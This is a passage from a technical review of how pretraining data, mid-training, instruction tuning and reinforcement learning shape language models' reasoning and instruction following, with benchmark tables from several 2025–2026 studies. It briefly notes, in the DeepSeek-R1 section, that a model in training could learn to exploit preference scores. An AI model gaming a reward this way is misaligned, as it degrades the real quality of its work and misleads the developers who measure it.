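Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, varied the pretraining data on a much larger scale. They first applied zero RL to the same two base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, on about 8,000 MATH problems. Qwen improved, and its correct answers gradually became longer. Llama typically opened with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. It improved very little and got worse on GSM8K.

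Wang and colleagues then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens before applying the same kind of reinforcement learning. They tried several mixtures of mathematical web pages, questions with short worked solutions, questions with long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and general instruction data. They report the final results as curves, so the table describes the effects without exact scores.

| Mid-training data | Effect on later reinforcement learning |
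|---|---|
| Web pages only | clear gain over the original Llama |
| 90% web pages, 10% short solutions | no better than web pages only |
| 89% web pages, 10% short solutions, 1% instruction data | better than without instruction data after 200 steps, with steadier response lengths |
| 90% web pages, 10% long traces | large gain over web pages only, but sudden drops in accuracy and very long responses |
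| 89% web pages, 10% long traces, 1% instruction data | better than without instruction data after 150 steps, but accuracy still fell later |

The rows with instruction data are the best evidence that instruction following matters. The short solutions did nothing by themselves but became useful when 1% instruction data was added. However, that 1% is about 200 million tokens, which isn't a trivial amount.

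The other rows fit the worked-reasoning explanation better. Llama improved after training on web pages alone, and long traces helped a lot without any general instruction data. Short solutions didn't help, though they should have if Llama had mainly needed to learn how to answer questions. But this may be because they came from less carefully selected web pages and didn't resemble the test problems. In later trials, Wang and colleagues got better results with solutions closer to competition mathematics.

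Instruction data also didn't fix the instability with long traces. Wang and colleagues fixed it mainly by changing the reinforcement learning. A prompt that described a conversation between a user and an assistant made response lengths grow more smoothly, but accuracy still declined late in training. They then limited responses to 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400, which kept training stable and accuracy improving.

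More mid-training helped even when its benefit was invisible beforehand. Checkpoints trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mathematical web pages had similar scores before reinforcement learning, but the second did better afterwards. (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had cleaned up these pages, so even they were not entirely free of an instruct model's influence.)

For the final OctoThinker models, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages. They then made three versions with another 20 billion tokens each. Every version received 10% instruction data and 30% questions with answers, but the answers were long traces, short solutions or a mixture. These are the 3-billion-parameter models' scores before reinforcement learning, with solved examples in the prompt:

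| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5% | 7.4% |
| After the first 200 billion tokens | 56.0% | 22.4% |
| Then long traces | 56.1% | 25.8% |
| Then a mixture of long and short | 64.4% | 30.8% |
| Then short solutions | 63.3% | 31.4% |

Of the three final versions, the one trained on long traces had the lowest scores on both tests before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, it did best and matched Qwen2.5-3B, with the other two slightly behind. At 1 billion parameters, the long-trace version did slightly worse than the others, so a very small model may not be able to make use of long traces.

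All three versions received instruction data, so this result doesn't establish whether Llama needed it to catch up with Qwen. It does show that models with equal amounts of instruction data can respond differently to reinforcement learning, depending on the kind of reasoning in their other data.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues found that the original Llama-3.2-3B gained very little from reinforcement learning. The model gained much more after further pretraining on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and also after additional training on concatenated questions and solutions. Wang and colleagues got only a marginal gain from a version of FineMath. The two groups used different prompts and training algorithms, so a corpus that works poorly in one setup may work well in another.

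Liu and colleagues also give a reason not to treat longer responses as evidence of better reasoning. The original version of GRPO divides each response's update by its length, so each token gets a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|},$$

where $A_i$ is the response's advantage and $|o_i|$ is its number of tokens. With an advantage of −1, each token of a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.002 if the answer has 500 tokens, but only −0.00025 if it has 4,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly, and responses can grow without the reasoning getting better. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, much of the growth in Llama's responses disappeared. Wang and colleagues also used GRPO, so accuracy is a safer guide than length in their experiments.

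### Reasoning data from the start of pretraining

Mid-training starts from a model whose earlier training data outsiders can't fully inspect. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Front-Loading Reasoning* by pretraining four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general web, mathematics and code data. For the other three, 20% of the data consisted of questions with reasoned answers. One of these three used a large and varied collection, another used a smaller set of high-quality long traces, and the third used both.

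Akter and colleagues then fine-tuned all four on the long traces. The table gives average accuracy in mathematics, including AIME, and scores on IFEval.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Mathematics | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 30.6% |
| None, with twice as much fine-tuning data | 48.1% | 32.7% |
| Long traces | 50.5% | 34.1% |
| Large, varied collection | 60.8% | 46.8% |
| Both | 64.7% | 49.8% |

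The gap remained after reinforcement learning. The model pretrained on both kinds of reasoning data scored 45.2% on AIME 2024 and 87.1% on MATH-500, compared with 12.3% and 72.1% for the model pretrained on neither.

Akter and colleagues conclude that later training can't fully make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they only doubled the fine-tuning data. The models given reasoning data in pretraining had seen about 200 billion tokens of it, probably far more than the doubling added. The amount of reasoning data may therefore matter more than when the model sees it.

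This comparison also can't separate the effect of instruction following from that of worked reasoning, because the added data contained both and the models that did better at mathematics also followed instructions better.

In a second comparison from the same study, Akter and colleagues took the three models with reasoning data in their pretraining and fine-tuned them on either the varied collection or the long traces. The models averaged 54.6% on IFEval and 32.3% in mathematics after training on the varied collection, compared with 43.6% and 58.7% after training on the long traces. The varied collection produced better instruction following but much worse mathematical reasoning, so the long traces are unlikely to work by improving instruction following.

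### Which explanation fits better

The evidence better supports the worked-reasoning explanation. Gandhi and colleagues held the question-and-answer format constant and still found a large difference, and Akter and colleagues found that performance on instruction following and mathematics can move in opposite directions. V3-Base also fits this explanation, since it rarely answered bare questions but was still trained into R1-Zero.

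Instruction data probably still helps some models. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a small amount lets a weak base model gain more from reinforcement learning. Some minimal amount might also be necessary, because every successful base model discussed here could have seen requests and answers in pretraining.

To rule that out, researchers would have to train a model on plenty of checking and backtracking written as ordinary prose, with no questions and answers. Wang and colleagues list separating the format from the content as future work. If such a model failed to learn from reinforcement learning, developers who filtered requests and answers out of pretraining would have to put some back. They could do so in mid-training and still skip a separate instruction-tuning stage.

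## Instruction following and reasoning across the training stages of released models

A model for everyday use has to follow instructions as well as reason, so developers add instruction data even if reasoning doesn't depend on it. They add it at different stages. DeepSeek-R1 received its general instruction data after it could already reason, the Olmo 3 instruct models started from reasoning models, and Mistral trained its reasoning and instruct models separately from the same base models.

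### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

After R1-Zero, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages, testing the model after each one:

1. A cold start on thousands of examples with conversational reasoning produced Dev1.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with the added reward for keeping to one language, produced Dev2.
3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a mixture of reasoning traces and other data, such as writing, produced Dev3.
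4. A second round of reinforcement learning produced R1. It lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general instruction data and preference scores only in the last 400.

The table gives the scores from *DeepSeek-R1*. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students. AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard, tests responses to user requests.

| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
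| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

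The first two columns show R1-Zero and Dev1, which were trained separately from V3-Base. Dev1 scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval and 19 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek plausibly attributes the lower AIME score to the small size of the cold-start dataset, but Dev1 didn't lose ability in training. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME when R1-Zero's training began, so the cold start probably raised its score by about 43 points. Dev1 also beat R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench.

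Dev1 was trained less than R1-Zero, in a different way, and on examples in a conversational style. The table can't show which of these differences explains its lower mathematics scores. To find out, DeepSeek would have had to give Dev1 the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero. Dev2 is the closest to that test, and it came within four points of R1-Zero on AIME. But Dev2's training included the language reward, which slightly lowers accuracy.

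The final R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, but 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond (about nine of the 198 questions) and 9.3 points lower on CNMO. The cold start and the language reward are more likely causes of these two gaps than general instruction data, because the gaps narrowed slightly in the last two stages, when DeepSeek added that data.

Most of the improvement in instruction following came from stages other than the reasoning training. The first round of reinforcement learning left IFEval almost unchanged and lowered Arena-Hard by about four points. IFEval then rose six points after training on the mixed data and five more in the final stage, which also raised AlpacaEval by 25 points. DeepSeek used preference scores only briefly because the model could learn to exploit them. It also based the helpfulness score only on the final answer, to interfere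 as little as possible with the reasoning.

The biggest difference on IFEval was between R1-Zero and Dev1, and it came from the cold start. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a model can learn a fair amount of general instruction following from narrow training data.

### Olmo 3: reasoning first, instructions second

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data and intermediate checkpoints. The Think models learn to reason at length through SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate scoring model. The Instruct models are trained in the same three ways to give short answers without a thinking stage, but they reverse the usual order by starting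 from the Think model's SFT checkpoint instead of the base model.

Ettinger and colleagues put the reasoning stage before instruction training because it gave the Instruct model a better start. They tested this by training an intermediate 7-billion-parameter Instruct model with and without the reasoning stage.

| | No reasoning SFT first | Reasoning SFT first |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.3 | 65.9 |
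| GPQA | 29.7 | 34.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.0 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| IFEval | 81.0 | 84.7 |
| Average | 44.5 | 47.8 |

Training a model to reason before instruction tuning improved its instruction following by almost four points, and its answers stayed short. But that model also had much more training, and its reasoning data included prompts about following instructions. Ettinger and colleagues didn't report results for instruction tuning first, so the result shows that starting with reasoning works well but leaves open whether it is the best order.

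The next table shows IFEval scores across the later training stages. The final score for the larger Think model is from version 3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, 7B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Instruct, 7B | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Think, 32B | 83.7 | 82.3 | 93.8 |
| Instruct, 32B | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

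At both sizes, the Think model started behind the Instruct model and finished ahead. The larger Think model also led by 68.1 to 39.7 on IFBench, a similar test with instructions that the team hadn't used during development. It scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, so one model can reason reliably and follow instructions well. This is probably because Ettinger and colleagues rewarded the Think models for meeting checkable instructions and for correct mathematics and code in the same run. Rewarding only instruction following raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, and mixing the tasks avoided the drop.

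The Instruct models illustrate how a model can lose reasoning ability when it learns to answer briefly. The 32-billion-parameter version started from a checkpoint trained on long reasoning, but scored only 8.2% on AIME 2025 after SFT. DPO raised the score to 23.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 57.9%.

### Zero RL on Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues also applied zero RL to the base model with 7 billion parameters. They removed training problems that overlapped with the pretraining data, which outsiders can't do for Qwen models because Qwen's data isn't public. In the mathematics run, accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose steeply over the first couple of hundred steps and then slowly, and coverage at $k = 32$ also rose. The scores before and after training were close to those from the DAPO project, which trained DAPO-Qwen-32B from a much larger base model for about ten times as many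 steps.

As a check, the team repeated the training with random rewards. Other researchers had seen random rewards improve a model's scores, possibly because the test problems were in its pretraining data and the training made it more likely to give memorised answers. Olmo 3 didn't improve with random rewards, so its gains in the original training probably came from learning to reason better.

The team deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's mid-training, so these runs don't show what zero RL does for a model that has never seen instructions. They left out most special formatting, though, and simple prompts worked much better than a template with thinking tags. An earlier base model with too little reasoning data didn't learn to backtrack or check its answers, and its responses stayed the same length throughout training. This supports the view that a base model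 mainly needs worked reasoning in its pretraining data.

### Where the answers become less varied

Reinforcement learning needs some variety among a model's attempts, and some developers worry that instruction tuning removes it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this on 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and used another model to turn each answer into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning. For $K$ answers, their main measure was the average distance between pairs:

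$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big).$$

If all the answers have the same meaning, $D$ is close to 0. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety came from SFT on reasoning traces. The Instruct model started from the resulting checkpoint, and its own SFT stage restored some of the variety before DPO removed it again. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the number of sources matters, because two models wrote all the reasoning traces while the instruction data came from a wider range of sources. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this.

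Training stages other than instruction tuning can also make answers more alike, and in this model family at least one had a larger effect. Some of this loss of variety is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 57–64% of the narrowing remained on the mathematics tasks and less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a programming test.

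Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring, so their measurements cover only final answers. Two attempts may reach the same answer through different reasoning, so the study can't show how much room is left for reinforcement learning to find better reasoning.

The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety but seemed unreliable. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, although every model solved at least 94% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. It would be strange if zero RL greatly improved a model on AIME but barely helped it with school problems. Some of the RL-Zero models were trained only on code or instruction following, which may explain part of the low scores. The test conditions may also have contributed, since Ettinger and colleagues found that the prompt template makes a large difference.

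The RL-Zero models also scored only 49% on IFEval, compared with 79% for Think. As with R1-Zero, zero RL alone didn't make the models good at following instructions.

### Ministral 3: separate routes from one base model

Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, describe a third arrangement. The French company Mistral released base, instruct and reasoning models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each reasoning model started from the pretrained checkpoint, not from the finished instruct model, and went through these stages:

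1. SFT on short examples from Mistral's general instruction data mixed with long reasoning traces.
2. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images.
3. Reinforcement learning on general requests, where a language model checked each response against a list of criteria and the reward was the share it met.
4. Preference training on pairs of the model's own responses, with the reasoning removed before scoring.

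Mistral therefore skipped a separate instruction-tuning stage and trained on instruction data and long reasoning traces at the same time. Reinforcement learning on general requests improved instruction following and chat, while scores in mathematics and science held steady or rose. This agrees with the Olmo 3 results and suggests that late training can improve instruction following without harming reasoning.

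The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 85.0% on AIME 2025. Mistral labels this score pass@16, which normally means the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts. But the company says it used this measure to reduce variance, so the figure is probably an average over 16 attempts. If the score does count problems solved at least once, it is much weaker evidence of reliability.

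Mistral also tried adding long reasoning traces to the instruct models' training data. This raised scores in mathematics and science, but the models began to second-guess themselves and think aloud in ways that Mistral considered unsuitable for ordinary chat. A developer can therefore have good reason to keep instruct and reasoning models separate, even if neither has to be trained first.

Instruction tuning may have influenced the base models too. Mistral made them by shrinking a larger model, Mistral Small 3.1, and training the smaller models to match the predictions of the larger one, the teacher. In a test with the smallest size, a base model trained with an instruction-tuned teacher was better at mathematics and code than one trained with a base teacher. *Ministral 3* doesn't make clear which kind of teacher the released models had.

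### Good reasoning with poor obedience

A finished model can be good at reasoning and bad at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that measures both on the same prompts. Each of its 420 mathematics problems comes with one, two or three checkable requirements, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas or ending with a particular phrase. The table shows how often some of the 23 tested models gave the right answer and how often they met every requirement.

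| | Right answer, no requirements | Right answer, with requirements | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 65.5% | 67.6% | 15.5% |
| s1-32B | 62.9% | 61.0% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.4% | 57.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.6% | 70.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | 64.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 46.9% | 37.1% | 9.1% |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which Hu and colleagues trained by zero RL, solved about two thirds of the problems but usually failed to meet at least one requirement. Including the requirements didn't lower its accuracy, perhaps because they had so little effect on its responses.

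Training a reasoning model from an instruct model doesn't guarantee that it will follow instructions much better. The model s1-32B, which was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a thousand reasoning traces, met all the requirements only 21.0% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct did even worse, although it is labelled an instruct model. This may be partly because it doesn't separate its reasoning from its answer, so a rule such as "no commas" applies to its reasoning too.

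The last column is a strict measure. If a model meets each requirement with probability $p$, independently of the others, it meets all of them on this benchmark in a share of prompts equal to

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3}{3},$$

because a third of the prompts have one requirement, a third have two and a third have three. With $p = 0.9$ this is about 81%, and with $p = 0.6$ it is only 39%. Qwen3-32B met 62.8% of the individual requirements and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B met 35.5%, so the gap between them is real but the strict scores make both look worse.

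### Does reasoning training reduce obedience?

Fu and colleagues also trained four small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in several ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with accuracy averaged over a set of mathematics benchmarks:

| | Accuracy | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| SFT on long traces | 23.1% | 7.9% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 32.8% | 7.6% |
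| Zero RL | 28.4% | 10.5% |
| Zero RL with a small format reward | 24.8% | 14.5% |

All four kinds of training improved accuracy but made the models worse at following instructions. SFT reduced instruction following the most, and a small reward for using the reasoning tags avoided most of the loss. For the other three models, most changes were only one or two points, too small to mean much with 420 prompts. SimpleRL-Zoo's zero-RL models also improved slightly on IFEval, so reasoning training doesn't always weaken instruction following.

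Fu and colleagues suspect that long chains of thought are part of the problem because they put thousands of tokens between the request and the answer. In three models, responses with longer chains met fewer requirements. But the length may not be the cause, since harder problems also lead to longer chains. Some long responses may also have hit the 16,384-token limit before they could end with the required phrase.

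Two experiments suggest that a model follows instructions less well when its answer is further from the request. In the first, the researchers made a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters keep thinking by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer requirements it met. In the second, they repeated the requirements at the end of the chain, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then met all of them in 59.3% of cases instead of 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

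In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to think step by step before answering, without any extra training, and 13 did worse on IFEval than when they answered directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while stronger models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 lost less than a point. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% and V3 scored 85.2%, but the two models differ in much more than whether they reason.

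Li, Yu and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning helped with some instructions, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter a certain number of times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and did not keep to a word limit, or added a helpful comment that broke a rule. With reasoning, the models' attention scores for the words of the instruction were also lower while they wrote the answer.

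More reasoning can also improve instruction following if the model uses it to check the instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 63.6% on IFEval when answering directly, 57.7% with plain step-by-step reasoning, and 74.3% when Li, Yu and colleagues had it review and correct its draft.

Models trained to reason may behave differently from instruct models that are only prompted to think. When Karouzos and colleagues kept Olmo 3's Think model from reasoning by giving it an empty thinking section, its IFEval score fell by 8%. The model wasn't trained to answer this way, so the test may exaggerate the benefit of thinking. Still, this drop and Think's high final scores together suggest that long reasoning doesn't have to make a model worse at following instructions.

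### Instruction tuning after reasoning training

If instruction tuning can come after reasoning training, developers need to know whether it damages the reasoning, a risk Sheikh (2026) examined in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*. The model trained on repeated solutions fell from 69.9% to 22.0% on AIME, but this was a deliberately harsh test that used three times the learning rate of the reasoning training. The AIME result also covers only 59 problems, so Sheikh relies mainly on 221 of the harder MATH-500 problems.

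Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions in three ways, with the same number of updates. The drilled model trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. The once-trained model trained on 4,480 different solutions once each. The third model trained on the drilled model's problems just as often, but with a new solution each time. Sheikh then tuned each model on everyday instructions, either for one ordinary pass through 8,544 examples or for 20 updates at the higher learning rate.

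| | Before instruction tuning | After one ordinary pass | After the harsh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no reasoning training | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| New solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The third model was trained on as few problems as the drilled model, but its performance did not drop, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. Ordinary instruction tuning lowered the drilled model's score by about nine points, a serious loss but much less dramatic than the AIME result.

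In all these tests, Sheikh opened the reasoning section for the models, which forced them to start by reasoning. When they could answer freely after the harsh test, none of them opened the section, including the once-trained model and the base model, and they solved only 22–34% of the problems. The instruction data contained no reasoning, and the models learned to answer without it. Tuning a reasoning model on such data can therefore stop it from reasoning even if it still has the ability. DeepSeek and Mistral mixed reasoning traces with their instruction data, which should help prevent this.

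The drilled model's ability was also easy to restore. Five updates on 160 new reasoning examples closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained model. Twenty updates on chat responses that included reasoning, but almost no mathematics, worked equally well. In a milder test, filling 6.25% of each batch with the original solutions prevented nearly all the damage. Sheikh trained only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA, so training the whole model could do more lasting harm.

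Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the untrained base model in this experiment, had no separate instruction-tuning stage, though its pretraining probably included many reasoning traces. It solved 94.7% of the MATH-500 problems when Sheikh opened the reasoning section for it and 74.7% without this help. With the section open, it also solved 75.8% of the AIME problems. Instruction tuning didn't make its reasoning more accurate, but a short round of training on its own solutions raised its accuracy without help to about 95%, so reasoning training alone taught it to use an ability it already had.
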